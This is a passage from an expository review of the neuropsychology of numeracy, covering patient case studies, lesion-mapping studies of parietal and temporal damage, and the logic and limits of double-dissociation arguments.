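### Small sets of dots

To test subitizing, the examiners showed one to eight white squares scattered on a black screen and asked for the number as fast as possible. The squares varied in size so that a brighter display did not always mean a larger number. The examiners ran ten trials for each number.

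Healthy people took almost the same time for one, two or three squares and then needed about 0.3 seconds for each additional one, which suggests that they recognized small sets at a glance and counted larger ones. BRI had the same pattern but was slower. In the small sets, each additional square added 77 milliseconds to her time, which was within the normal range (z = 1.05), but beyond three squares she needed over a second for each one. Difficulty in reciting number words would slow counting in this way.

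LEC took half a second longer for each additional square, even in sets of one to three. She seemed to be counting quantities that other people recognize at a glance. But she made only 2 errors in 80 trials, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

A lack of confidence could have explained why LEC seemed unable to subitize. An earlier patient, Charles, had also seemed unable to, but he performed normally when examiners showed him the dots very briefly. Lemer and colleagues therefore flashed sets of one to six dots at LEC for half a second, too briefly for her to count them. Her error rate rose to 24%, and she sometimes called one dot "two" and two dots "three". Simultagnosia does not easily explain these answers, since people who cannot see several objects at once should report too few.

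Both patients were slow at counting larger sets, but probably for different reasons. BRI was slow at reciting the number words. LEC may have recited them well enough but had to count the squares one at a time, because she could not pick them out in groups of two or three as healthy people often do.

### Comparing and adding large quantities

The last tasks used numbers from 11 to 99, shown as numerals or as clouds of dots. A yellow number appeared for 0.4 seconds, then a blue one for the same time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate the larger. The larger number was about 1.3, 1.5 or 2 times the smaller. In a harder version, two yellow numbers, such as 12 and 22, appeared one after the other, and the patient decided whether their sum was larger or smaller than a blue number, such as 67.

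A dot task has to ensure that people judge number and not some other visual property. More dots usually cover more of the screen, for example, so someone could choose the more numerous cloud by its area. Lemer and colleagues varied dot size, density, brightness and total area so that relying on any one of them would give the right answer on only half of the trials.

BRI was slow but made no more errors than healthy people in any of the four conditions. She could judge whether two clouds of dots together outnumbered a third, although she could not say what 3 × 4 is. LEC was near chance with dots, even when one cloud had twice as many dots as the other (72 against 36), and she also did badly with numerals. Her results are the clearest support for a shared quantity system, because her deficit extended to material without symbols or arithmetic.

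LEC's errors did not depend much on the ratio between the numbers. If her sense of quantity had only become less precise, then under Weber's law she should have made fewer errors at a ratio of 2 than at 1.3. She may have lost the sense of quantity altogether, but difficulty with another part of the task could produce the same result. The numbers appeared briefly, one after the other, so she had to take in each one quickly and remember the first. Her simultagnosia and poor verbal short-term memory could have made this harder.

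Lemer and colleagues accept that poor vision may have contributed to LEC's failure with dots. They argue that it cannot explain her other difficulties, because she also failed with numerals and found estimating harder than exact addition, although the two tasks looked almost the same on screen. They suggest that later studies use sounds as well as dots, and acknowledge that two patients are too few to establish firmly which deficits occur together.

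Parietal damage does not generally cause difficulty like LEC's. Cappelletti, Butterworth and Kopelman (2011), in *Numeracy Skills in Patients With Degenerative Disorders and Focal Brain Lesions*, tested 36 patients, six of them with parietal lesions, and found that all could accurately judge whether a digit was larger or smaller than 5. The parietal patients were slow but, like healthy people, responded faster to digits further from 5. However, this test was much easier than LEC's and included no dots, so these patients might have failed where she did.

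### IH's decline over three years

BRI's results come from a short period in a disease that lasts for years. *Dissociations in numerical abilities revealed by progressive cognitive decline* (Cappelletti, Kopelman and colleagues, 2005) describes another patient, IH, who was followed from October 1997 to August 2000. IH, a former banker, had semantic dementia and severe shrinkage of the left temporal lobe. He could not name any of 15 real objects, but he could handle money and tell the time. Until March 2000, he compared numerals and sets of dots without error and placed numbers correctly on a line.

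His scores in arithmetic, in percent correct, changed unevenly.

| Task | Controls | Oct 1997 – Aug 1998 | Oct 1998 – Feb 1999 | Mar 1999 – Mar 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit addition | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Single-digit subtraction | 100 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Single-digit multiplication | 90 | 73 | 84 | 73 |
| Written multiplication, larger numbers | 95 | 69 | 55 | 48 |
| Written subtraction, larger numbers | 98 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

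In the second period, IH recalled fewer of the answers to single-digit multiplication problems and worked more of them out. For 8 × 6, he would double the 6 and add up four twelves. He used this method on 7% of the problems in the first period, always correctly, and on 37% in the second, with errors on about a third of those. His overall score of 84% in the second period looked like an improvement and was within one standard deviation of the healthy average, so, as with DRC, it partly concealed the loss of arithmetic facts.

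With larger numbers, IH first used the procedure taught in school. He later abandoned it for procedures of his own, even when the examiners encouraged him to use it. To multiply 23 by 35, he multiplied 35 by 10, wrote down 350 twice and added 3 × 35 to reach 805. For 19 × 17, he took 20 × 17 and subtracted 17. By the third period, he had stopped using this shortcut and was breaking the steps into smaller ones. For example, he might double 35 several times to get 350. The longer calculations were harder to keep track of, and he often stopped before finishing.

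Cappelletti and colleagues conclude that IH lost facts and procedures but kept his conceptual knowledge, his understanding of what the operations do and how they relate. His methods are good evidence for this, because someone who solves 19 × 17 as 20 × 17 − 17 must understand that multiplication is repeated addition, and IH used his methods only where they were mathematically appropriate. The examiners could not test this knowledge directly because he would not have understood the questions.

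His mistakes with 0 and 1 are harder to reconcile with intact understanding. In the second period, he failed 21 of 35 problems that a simple rule would solve, such as 4 × 0 or 1 × 4. Cappelletti and colleagues classify these rules separately from conceptual knowledge, but a person who thinks of multiplication as repeated addition should see that one four is four. His understanding was probably incomplete, but good enough for him to construct new methods.

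IH resembles BRI in losing multiplication while keeping comparison. His case provides no evidence about approximation because he did not understand that task's instructions. Other patients with semantic dementia differ from both. Diesfeldt (1993) followed a man for 18 months who lost multiplication facts but, unlike IH, kept his calculation procedures. Zamarian, Karner and colleagues (2006), in *Knowing 7 x 8, but not the meaning of 'elephant'*, note that some patients retain even the multiplication facts. But Julien, Neary and Snowden (2010), in *Personal Experience and Arithmetic Meaning in Semantic Dementia*, report that arithmetic tends to be worse in patients whose semantic disorder is more severe. Semantic dementia can therefore spare much of arithmetic, but arithmetic may still decline as the disease progresses.

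### What a record over time adds

LEC and BRI differed in age, disease, education and the location of their damage. LEC said she had practiced arithmetic a great deal since childhood, which may be one reason she kept her addition and multiplication facts. Researchers who follow one person can compare each result with that person's earlier ones, so differences in schooling and lifelong habits matter less. IH used the ordinary written procedure in his early tests, so his later methods were replacements for it rather than techniques he had always preferred.

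Tracking a patient's decline also shows the order in which abilities fail, but one patient provides only one order. Healthy people in IH's study made more errors in multiplication than in addition or subtraction, so IH could have lost multiplication early partly because it is harder. Cappelletti and colleagues reply that the methods he used instead were more complicated than the procedure he had lost. Those methods were certainly longer, but most of their steps were additions and doublings, which he could still do. A patient who lost comparison or subtraction first, as LEC's results suggest might happen, would be stronger evidence against an explanation based on difficulty.

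In the final tests, in August 2000, IH made no response when asked to compare numbers, but he could still say how many dots were on a card and solved 73% of single-digit additions. Given his earlier records and his severe trouble understanding language by then, it is more likely that he no longer understood what the examiners wanted him to do than that he had lost the ability to judge magnitude. An examiner who saw only the final results might have concluded that he had lost this ability and kept his addition facts.

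## Which parietal damage goes with which loss

If the contrast between LEC's parietal damage and BRI's temporal damage holds in general, the site of a lesion should predict which number skills a person loses. This is hard to test within the parietal lobe, because theorists have assigned several number skills to neighboring parts of it and a stroke rarely damages only one of those parts.

### The three-circuit proposal

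In 2003, Dehaene, Piazza, Pinel and Cohen proposed that the parietal lobe contains three circuits for numbers. In their account, the intraparietal sulcus in both hemispheres represents quantity. The left angular gyrus handles numbers in verbal form and helps recall arithmetic facts. The posterior superior parietal cortex, the upper rear part of the lobe on both sides, directs attention along the number line. The proposal revised the triple-code model by adding a parietal area to the verbal system and separating attention from quantity.

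Under this proposal, damage confined to the intraparietal sulcus should impair comparison and approximation, and damage confined to the left angular gyrus should impair multiplication. Damage to the posterior superior parietal cortex should disturb tasks such as placing numbers on a line but spare arithmetic facts. Many of the later studies that support these assignments used brain scans of healthy people. The scans show where activity rises during a task, but an active region may not be necessary for the task, and lesion studies can help show whether it is.

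### Twenty-seven patients with left parietal lesions

Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) reviewed the published single cases in *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*. They searched three databases for patients with a lesion in or near the parietal lobe, a set of number tests and at least one image of the lesion. They expected to find damage on either side, but 27 patients had left-sided lesions and only two had right-sided ones. They excluded those two because it was unclear which functions each of their hemispheres handled. MAR was one of the two, and BOO's lesion lay outside the parietal lobe, so the review includes neither of the patients whom Dehaene and Cohen contrasted. It does include DRC, NAU, ATH and LEC.

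The researchers used two criteria for damage to the intraparietal sulcus. The original paper had to mention the sulcus, and the lesion, redrawn as a sphere on a standard brain, had to overlap a part of the sulcus linked to number tasks in brain scans. Eight patients met both criteria, 14 met one, and five met neither.

The number tests fell into four domains. Approximation covered estimating the number of dots in a set and choosing the larger of two numerals or two sets. Calculation covered all four arithmetic operations. A third domain, ordinality and cardinality, covered counting, ordering numbers and labeling positions on a number line. Transcoding covered converting a number from one form to another, such as writing a spoken number in digits. The table shows how many of the tested patients were impaired in each domain.

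| Domain | Clear damage to the intraparietal sulcus | Other left parietal damage | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 4 of 7 | 0 of 18 | 0.003 |
| Calculation | 4 of 8 | 18 of 19 | 0.017 |
| Ordinality and cardinality | 2 of 4 | 6 of 15 | 1.0 |
| Transcoding | 2 of 6 | 9 of 16 | 0.64 |

Only four of the 25 patients tested on approximation had trouble with it, and all four were among the seven with clear damage to the intraparietal sulcus. If the lesion site made no difference, the probability of this result would be about 0.003, because only 35 of the 12,650 possible groups of four patients come entirely from those seven. That is below the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers adopted because they were testing four domains. The pattern also appeared when they analyzed numerals (p = 0.005) and dots (p = 0.012) separately.

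The other three tested patients with damage to the sulcus could still approximate. Damage there seems to make the deficit more likely but not certain. Duricy and colleagues suggest that the intact right sulcus may compensate in some people.

The result depends on how the researchers sorted a few lesions. If three of the unimpaired patients in the comparison group had damage to the sulcus, the probability would rise to 210/12,650, or 0.017, and miss the threshold. This is possible because 14 patients in that group met one of the two criteria. NAU is in the group even though his lesion was large. Requiring the original paper to mention the sulcus may also have introduced a bias. All four patients with impaired approximation come from papers published in 2003 or later, when researchers had reason to look for damage there. The papers on DRC and NAU date from 1982 and 1991, when neurologists had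 less reason to mention it.

Calculation showed the opposite tendency. Patients with clear damage to the sulcus had fewer calculation problems than the others, although the difference was not significant after correction. This doesn't fit well with the view that calculation depends on the sense of quantity. However, all four patients who failed at approximation also failed at calculation, as that view predicts. Another 17 patients failed at calculation but passed the approximation tests, so there must be other ways to lose the ability to calculate.

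No patient in the review failed at approximation and passed at calculation, so the two domains show only a single dissociation. This could be because hospital tests for people with brain damage usually include some calculation but no approximation, so a person who had lost only the sense of quantity might never come to a researcher's attention. The domains are also too broad to test the contrast between BOO and MAR, because they group multiplication with subtraction. LEC, for example, counts as impaired in calculation although she made hardly more errors in multiplication than healthy people.

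The review has less evidence about the attention circuit. In 2009, Pia and colleagues described a patient with neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, and a disturbed mental number line. She could still approximate and calculate, which fits the idea that attention and quantity are separate. But her lesion was one of the eight with clear damage to the intraparietal sulcus, and the proposal assigns attention to a different area. Patients with right-sided lesions would help here, because a review of left-sided lesions cannot show how much estimation or the mental number line depends on the right parietal lobe. Dellatolas and colleagues compared 56 people with left-hemisphere damage and 24 with right-hemisphere damage, and the right-hemisphere group struggled most with estimation and number lines.

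### Mapping lesions in 103 stroke survivors

Single cases reach the literature because someone found them interesting. Recruiting people with strokes regardless of their symptoms avoids this selection bias, and the same team did so in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, November 2025). They tested 104 people at least six months after a left-hemisphere stroke and analyzed data from 103.

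The researchers measured approximation with 96 trials per person. In each trial, they showed two clouds of dots for three quarters of a second and asked which had more. They measured precise numeracy by averaging the results of tests in which people pointed to a number they heard, wrote numbers in digits, and chose the answers to written calculations. None of the tests required speech, so a person who could not say a number could still do well.

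The researchers then traced each lesion on a brain scan and fitted the tracing to a standard brain so they could compare the same voxel, a small cube of tissue, across people. They used a statistical model to look for patterns of damaged voxels that went with low scores, accounting for age, education and total lesion size. Because some of the many voxels would appear to matter by chance, they ran 5,000 random permutations to estimate how large a cluster of such voxels chance would produce. They repeated the analysis with the severity of each person's aphasia included.

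For precise numeracy, the researchers found one very large cluster in both the front of the temporal lobe and the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes areas important for speech (p = 0.0004). The cluster disappeared when they adjusted for aphasia, so language problems could explain why people with this damage did badly on precise numeracy. Part of the overlap with language comes from the tests, because the battery used to measure aphasia includes pointing to spoken numbers. After the adjustment, weaker associations appeared in the rear of the temporal lobe and in the caudate nucleus and thalamus, two structures below the cortex, but none formed a cluster larger than chance would produce.

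Low approximation scores went with damage to the front part of the intraparietal sulcus, as the researchers had predicted, and also to the angular gyrus, the precentral gyrus and part of the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the temporal lobe. No cluster was significant after the correction for chance (the smallest p was 0.22). Duricy and colleagues describe their results as strong evidence that the two skills have distinct patterns in the brain, but only the link between precise numeracy and language areas passed their own test. They also analyzed each skill separately. A region can appear in one map but not the other by chance, so a firm claim of separate locations would need a direct comparison of the two maps.

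The study may have missed a real effect because the participants' average aphasia score was close to the normal range, their lesions covered less than 5% of the left hemisphere on average, and everyone had an undamaged right hemisphere. The precise tasks also used numerals and number words, whereas the approximate task used only dots. Even with a larger sample, any difference between the two maps could come from the use of symbols as easily as from the need for an exact answer. Lemer and colleagues had avoided this problem with LEC and BRI by also testing approximation with numerals.

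### The dispute over the angular gyrus

Researchers first linked the left angular gyrus to arithmetic facts by studying brain damage, and later by using brain scans. In an experiment by Delazer and colleagues (2003), adults practiced difficult multiplications such as 17 × 26 for five days. In scans afterwards, the left angular gyrus was more active for practiced problems than for new ones, while the intraparietal sulcus and frontal areas were more active for new problems. This suggests that people worked out the new answers and remembered the practiced ones, and that the angular gyrus was involved in remembering.

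Later work weakened that interpretation. The angular gyrus also responds when people learn material unrelated to mathematics, according to *The two-network framework of number processing* (Klein and Knops, 2023), so its activity might reflect something general about practiced material. Recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain also suggest that some activity attributed to the angular gyrus in group studies may come from the neighboring intraparietal sulcus, because averaging over many brains blurs the border between them. A training study by Bloechle and colleagues (2016) pointed instead to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for forming memories. Its activity rose as people moved from working out answers to remembering them.

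*A neural disconnection hypothesis on impaired numerical processing* (Klein, Moeller and Willmes, 2013) collects cases of severe multiplication deficits with little or no damage to the left angular gyrus. The patients include BOO; ATH, whose lesion seems to have spared the rear part of the gyrus; and VP, who had Alzheimer's disease. Conversely, Van Harskamp and Cipolotti reported damage to the left angular gyrus without a multiplication deficit. Neither combination should occur if the brain stored multiplication facts only in that gyrus.

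Stimulation evidence supports a role for the angular gyrus in arithmetic, though perhaps not one specific to multiplication. In an experiment that Klein and Knops cite, disrupting the gyrus with magnetic pulses made people worse at simple multiplication and simple subtraction, but not at harder problems in either operation. This suggests that the gyrus matters for answers people remember, whatever the operation.

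### How a cut connection differs from a lost store

Klein and colleagues proposed an explanation for the patients whose angular gyrus was intact. Brain areas communicate through bundles of nerve fibers in the white matter, and a lesion can cut these bundles without damaging the areas they connect. The researchers reexamined the scans of WT, a 49-year-old former post-office clerk who had lost his multiplication facts after bleeding near the left basal ganglia. His angular gyrus and the nearby language areas were undamaged, but the lesion had cut both main pathways connecting them to the frontal lobe.

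If a lesion destroys the tissue that holds arithmetic facts, the person cannot recall them however the examiner asks. If it cuts a connection to or from that tissue, the facts may survive, but whether the person can answer may depend on how the problem is presented and how they have to respond. In that case, the lesion shows where the connecting fibers pass, which can be far from where the brain stores the facts.

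The split-brain patient who could compare digits on the left side of her view, but not read them aloud or calculate with them, is a clear example of a lost connection. Cohen and Dehaene (1996), in *Cerebral networks for number processing*, describe her as a right-handed former draughtswoman of 30. A stroke, not surgery, had damaged her corpus callosum, so she is a better guide to ordinary brains than most split-brain patients, who had severe epilepsy from childhood. When digits appeared on the right, and so reached her left hemisphere, she did all three tasks almost normally. Her arithmetic facts were intact, but digits that arrived in the right hemisphere could not reach them.

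Cohen and Dehaene also tested what information could cross between her hemispheres. They flashed one digit on each side and asked whether the two were the same. She was wrong on 48% of trials, no better than guessing. When both digits appeared on the left, she was wrong on only 1.6% of trials, so her right hemisphere could recognize them. When she had to match a digit on one side with a pattern of dots on the other, she was wrong on 21% of trials. They concluded that a digit's exact identity could not cross but that some information about its approximate value could.

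This leaves some doubt about which hemisphere made her comparisons. If approximate size could cross between hemispheres, her left hemisphere may have helped decide which of two digits on the left was larger. Surgical split-brain patients can also compare digits on the left that they cannot read aloud, which further supports the right hemisphere's ability to compare. But the dissociation goes in the same direction in all of these patients. The right hemisphere can compare numbers but not calculate, and comparison may simply be the easier task.

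It is harder to show that WT had lost a connection to stored multiplication facts and not the facts themselves, because the evidence comes mainly from his scans. He practiced multiplication twice a day for four weeks and improved dramatically, and activity increased in his right angular gyrus. He may have gained another route to facts he still had, or he may have relearned them in the right hemisphere. Improvement on problems he had not practiced would favor the first explanation. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that damage to the basal ganglia may also have contributed to his deficit.

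BOO's case has the same ambiguity. Dehaene and Cohen attributed her loss of multiplication to a damaged loop through the basal ganglia, but the published drawings of her lesion suggest that the lesion also cut one of the pathways that WT had lost. That pathway runs beside the basal ganglia, so a single stroke can easily damage both. Under either explanation, BOO lost multiplication facts but kept her sense of quantity. The explanations differ in what this implies about where the brain stores those facts.

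### Disconnection soon after a stroke and years later

In a 2023 study, Smaczny and colleagues tested the idea in groups of patients who had recently had a first stroke on one side of the brain. Multiplication deficits were associated with damage to the connections of the left angular gyrus, especially those to the language areas of the temporal lobe. Patients with right-sided strokes had no such deficits, and scores for addition and subtraction were close to perfect. The result could reconcile the conflicting single cases, because an undamaged angular gyrus can still be cut off from the areas it works with.

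The researchers estimated these disconnections using an atlas of the fiber pathways in healthy brains. They placed each patient's lesion on the atlas and calculated what percentage of the fibers at each point the lesion would cut. This method assumes that each patient's pathways followed the usual course.

Smaczny, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic fact retrieval deficits in chronic stroke*, then applied the method to 92 people, on average three years after a left-hemisphere stroke. The patients solved 73% of single-digit multiplications, compared with 93% of additions and 94% of subtractions. The researchers excluded rule-based problems and counted any response that took longer than ten seconds as an error. They also adjusted for lesion size and for how well each person could read numbers aloud, which reduces the risk of mistaking a reading problem like that of GOD and SMA for a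 loss of arithmetic facts.

This time, there was no link with the left angular gyrus. Patients who did poorly at multiplication tended to have cut connections between the left hippocampus and neighboring areas and both left frontal and right parietal areas, as well as damage to fibers in the rear of the corpus callosum. Smaczny and colleagues propose that the two studies captured different problems. In their account, people do badly soon after a stroke because they cannot retrieve the facts they knew. Years later, many have relearned the facts, and those who still do badly are the ones who could not relearn them. All of the patients had completed a rehabilitation program that included arithmetic training, and all reported that they had also tried to relearn the facts outside it.

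If this is right, Bloechle's imaging results and the angular gyrus evidence do not conflict. The hippocampus would be necessary while a person learns a fact, and a network around the angular gyrus would retrieve the fact once it was well established. However, the two stroke studies tested different people, and the later one tested each person at a single stage. Without a score from soon after the stroke, researchers cannot tell who relearned the facts and who never lost them. They would need to follow the same patients from the first weeks onward to show that damage around the hippocampus prevents relearning.

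The group studies found no patients like MAR or LEC. In the 2025 study, the few patients who had trouble with addition or subtraction had even more trouble with multiplication. This would be expected if multiplication were simply the hardest of the three. Klein and Knops argue instead that each hemisphere can process magnitude by itself, so damage on one side should leave that ability largely intact, whereas arithmetic facts depend on the left hemisphere alone.

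LEC is a problem for this account because her lesion was on the left and she was near chance with dots. JD, a woman in her early twenties with a small stroke in the left intraparietal sulcus, is also a problem. Gliksman, Naparstek and colleagues (2017) compared her with students in *Visual and Imagery Magnitude Comparisons Are Affected Following Left Parietal Lesion*. Her lesion had not touched any major fiber pathway, so a cut connection is an unlikely explanation. When healthy people judge which of two digits is printed larger, they respond faster if that digit is also the larger number, because they notice the value without trying. JD showed no such benefit. Numbers close in value also slowed her more than they slowed the students.

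JD had a similar problem when she imagined two clock faces and decided which pair of hands formed the wider angle. She was as accurate as the students but much slower, and she was again unusually sensitive to small differences. Her lesion therefore seems to have affected comparison of sizes in general, not just numbers. Her slow but accurate answers also show how the stroke studies could miss the effects of some one-sided damage. Those studies scored only whether an answer was correct within ten seconds, which Klein and Knops point out leaves the undamaged hemisphere plenty of time to compensate. Slow responses are easier to reconcile with their account than LEC's errors, though LEC's simultagnosia may have caused some of those errors.

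### Facts without meaning in JG and magnitude without symbols in MC

Delazer and Benke's 1997 patient JG, a 56-year-old woman, fits the three-circuit proposal poorly. Surgeons had operated on a tumor at her left intraparietal sulcus. According to Gliksman and colleagues, she still knew her multiplication facts and could carry out arithmetic procedures, but could not explain what multiplication means. She could decide whether a digit was larger or smaller than 5, but more slowly than healthy people.

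BOO and IH had the opposite pattern: they had lost multiplication facts but could still work some of them out. Together with JG, they suggest that knowing facts such as 3 × 9 = 27 is separate from understanding multiplication, and that either can be lost without the other. JG's preserved facts fit a verbal memory that does not depend on meaning. Her other results are harder to explain, because none of the three parietal circuits is thought to represent what an operation does. If the quantity circuit held that knowledge, losing it should also cause a clear deficit in comparison. JG's slowness may be a sign of such a deficit. Comparing a digit with 5 is an easy test, and she might have done worse with dots or two-digit numerals.

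In their review, Duricy and colleagues classify JG differently, placing her in the group without clear damage to the sulcus and counting her calculation as impaired. Her multiplication could still be intact, because they count a patient as impaired in a domain if she fails any one of its tests. Her grouping matters more for the main result. If she belongs with the patients who had damage to the sulcus, then only four of the eight tested patients in that group had trouble with approximation. The probability would then rise from 0.003 to 0.006, but the association would remain.

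In 2001, Polk and colleagues reported the case of MC, a 65-year-old woman with aphasia and a small left parietal lesion. She had trouble with calculation, counting and number sequences, and transcoding, but her approximation was intact, according to the review. Polk and colleagues described this as a dissociation between symbolic number knowledge and analogue magnitude information, the sense of size that people use for dots or lengths. Her case fits the review's main finding because her lesion did not clearly involve the intraparietal sulcus. It is less helpful for deciding whether the important division is between exact and approximate knowledge, because the tasks she failed required both symbols and exact answers.

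## What a double dissociation between patients can prove

Inferring separate brain systems from a pair of patients like BOO and MAR follows an argument that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber made in 1955. Teuber started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination, and asked whether those lobes serve vision specifically. Showing that the same damage spares touch would not settle this, because visual discrimination might simply be more vulnerable to damage. He therefore looked for a lesion elsewhere that impairs touch and spares vision, and called the two results together a double dissociation.

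### Teuber's argument and its assumptions

The philosopher Martin Davies reconstructs the reasoning step by step in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Applied to numbers, it starts with patient A, who has lost arithmetic facts but can still compare numbers, and patient B, who shows the opposite pattern. A has lost arithmetic facts, so they depend on an area that includes A's lesion. B has kept them, so that area does not extend as far as B's lesion. B fails at comparison, so A's success can't be explained by comparison being easy enough to survive any damage. Comparison must therefore need something at the site of B's lesion that arithmetic facts do not need. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

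Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, though he later said this did not make the argument less valuable. Many later researchers dropped Teuber's requirement that the two lesions be in different places, because they wanted to learn how the mind is organized, regardless of where its parts are located.

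To draw conclusions about healthy minds from patients, these researchers assume that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. They also assume that damage can remove or weaken a component, or a connection between components, but cannot add a new one. Alfonso Caramazza called this assumption transparency in 1986, and Max Coltheart later called it subtractivity. If it were false, a patient's behavior might come from a component that developed after the injury and that no healthy person has.

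The multiplication methods IH invented fit this assumption, because he built them from additions and doublings he could already do. WT's case is harder to reconcile with it. If his right angular gyrus took over multiplication during four weeks of practice, his brain may have reorganized, and his later scores would be a poor guide to how healthy people multiply.

Caramazza also assumed that all healthy people have the same components, though these may work better in some people than in others. The assumption concerns what the components do, so it would hold even if MAR's brain were a mirror image of the usual layout. Differences in schooling are a more practical problem, because a person who never learned the multiplication table would look like someone who had lost it. BOO had been a schoolteacher and had almost certainly known that 2 × 3 is 6.

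### A single shared resource

In 1930 Karl Lashley reported that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, disturbed its ability to run a complex maze. The rat could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half of its cortex. This single dissociation does not require separate systems, because both abilities might draw on the same tissue, with the complex maze needing more of it.

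The same explanation could apply to a patient who has lost arithmetic facts but can still compare numbers. Suppose that both tasks depend on one resource R, which is 1 in a healthy person and falls toward 0 with damage. Let accuracy be

comparison = min(1, 2R)

facts = R.

Comparison needs only half of the resource to be perfect, while any loss at all reduces accuracy on facts.

| R | Comparison | Facts |
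|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% |

At R = 0.5, the patient compares numbers perfectly but gets half of the facts wrong, even though the two tasks don't rely on separate systems. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artifact, which Tim Shallice examined in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*.

No value of R gives a higher score on facts than on comparison, so this account cannot explain a patient with the reverse pattern. Someone who scored 94% on facts and 70% on comparison would need R = 0.94 for the first score and R = 0.35 for the second. A crossed pair of patients, in which each is better than the other at one of the tasks, also rules out any other formula in which having more of the resource never makes a person worse at either task. If patient A beats patient B at comparison, A must have more of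 the resource, so A cannot be worse at facts.

Each patient must outperform the other on one of the tasks; it isn't enough for each to have a different better task. If both tasks depend on a single resource R, with facts = R and comparison = 3R² − 2R³, comparison falls slowly at first and then steeply as R declines. A mildly damaged patient with R = 0.75 would score 84% on comparison and 75% on facts, while a severely damaged patient with R = 0.25 would score 16% on comparison and 25% on facts. Damage to a single resource would then leave one patient better at comparison and the other better at facts, but the mildly damaged patient would still outperform the other on both tasks.

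BRI and LEC barely pass this test on multiplication and subtraction, because LEC was far better at multiplication but BRI was better at subtraction by only one problem in 54. They pass it easily on multiplication and dots, because BRI compared clouds of dots as accurately as healthy people while LEC was near chance. The dot tasks are therefore much stronger evidence against a single resource than the subtraction scores are.

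### When one process can mimic a crossed pair

Even a crossed pair does not always rule out a single process. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that researchers can construct single processes that mimic double dissociations as well as single ones. This is possible if a change that helps one task harms the other. Imagine that the brain has a setting p between 0 and 1, with

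comparison = min(1, 2p)

facts = min(1, 2(1 − p)).

Healthy people have p = 0.5 and do both tasks perfectly. A lesion that raises p to 0.9 leaves comparison perfect but reduces accuracy on facts to 20%. A lesion that lowers p to 0.1 does the opposite. The two patients form a perfect double dissociation, although they differ only in p.

Dunn and Kirsner propose looking instead for a reversed association, which requires both a crossed pair and a pair in which one person is better than the other at both tasks. In the example, everyone is perfect at one task or the other, so no one can be better than someone else at both. A single patient with a partial loss of both abilities would refute the example. MAR is probably such a patient, because he made errors in comparison and knew most, but not all, of the multiplication table. Healthy people are better than he was at both tasks, and he and BOO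 are a crossed pair.

Kadlec and van Rooij show in *Beyond Existence* that a reversed association rules out a single process if performance on each task always improves, or always worsens, as a process becomes more efficient. They also show that a crossed pair is enough to rule one out if performance on every task improves with every process, and any processes that depend on each other improve together. This is an assumption, though a natural one about brain damage.

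Neither pattern shows that each task has its own process. Suppose that v is the efficiency of a verbal system and q that of a quantity system, and that accuracy is

facts = 0.8v + 0.2q

comparison = 0.2v + 0.8q.

Destroying the verbal system leaves the score for arithmetic facts at 20% and the score for comparison at 80%. Destroying the quantity system reverses the scores. Both tasks use both systems, so neither system is a "multiplication module". Kadlec and van Rooij also show that a reversed association can arise when two processes depend on each other, for example when one becomes weaker as the other becomes stronger. Results from two patients can therefore be good evidence that there is more than one process, but they show much less about what the processes do.

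### Damage to networks and to a microprocessor

Computer simulations show how easily a researcher could misidentify the processes behind a double dissociation. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words such as "chair" better than abstract words, and others show the reverse. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced both deficits by damaging a neural network that had learned to read. The network had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, so the patients' deficits don't prove that the brain has them.

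*Commentary on Thomas*, by McClelland and Lupyan, explains how damage to a single network could hurt either abstract or concrete words more. The network turned a word's written form into its meaning, represented as a set of features. Feed-forward connections carried activity from the spelling toward the meaning, and recurrent connections let the features reinforce one another. Concrete words had more features, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Lesions to the feed-forward connections therefore usually hurt abstract words more, and lesions to the recurrent connections usually hurt concrete words more, though random damage to either set could sometimes produce the opposite pattern.

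The dissociation revealed a real difference between two parts of the network, but it would be a mistake to name those parts after the tasks that failed. This is less of a problem for the triple-code model than it may seem, because the model attributes BOO's loss of facts to verbal memory, not to a multiplication module. Plaut's result counts more directly against inferring a separate memory store for each arithmetic operation from the fact that patients can lose the operations separately.

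Chance differences between lesions can also produce misleading pairs. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett describe a network with a single route and mechanism that still showed apparent double dissociations. They argue that these were the tails of the bell curve of the network's performance. For example, suppose 1,000 copies of a network that is equally good at two tasks are damaged. If the differences between the two scores follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, about 23 copies will be at least 20 points worse at one task, and about 23 will be at least 20 points worse at the other. A report of only one copy from each tail would seem to show two separate systems.

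Published single cases are open to this objection. A gap as large as the one between BRI and LEC in multiplication (78% errors against 6%) is less likely to come from the tails of a narrow curve. But nobody knows how wide the curve would be for brain lesions, and the group studies of stroke found no patient like MAR or LEC.

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, and disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran one of three video games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, though none is dedicated to a particular game. Transistors form small circuits that do simple jobs such as adding two bits, and different programs happen to depend on different circuits. A neuropsychologist could have mistaken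 these results for evidence of a *Donkey Kong* system and a *Space Invaders* system.

### Replies to the objections

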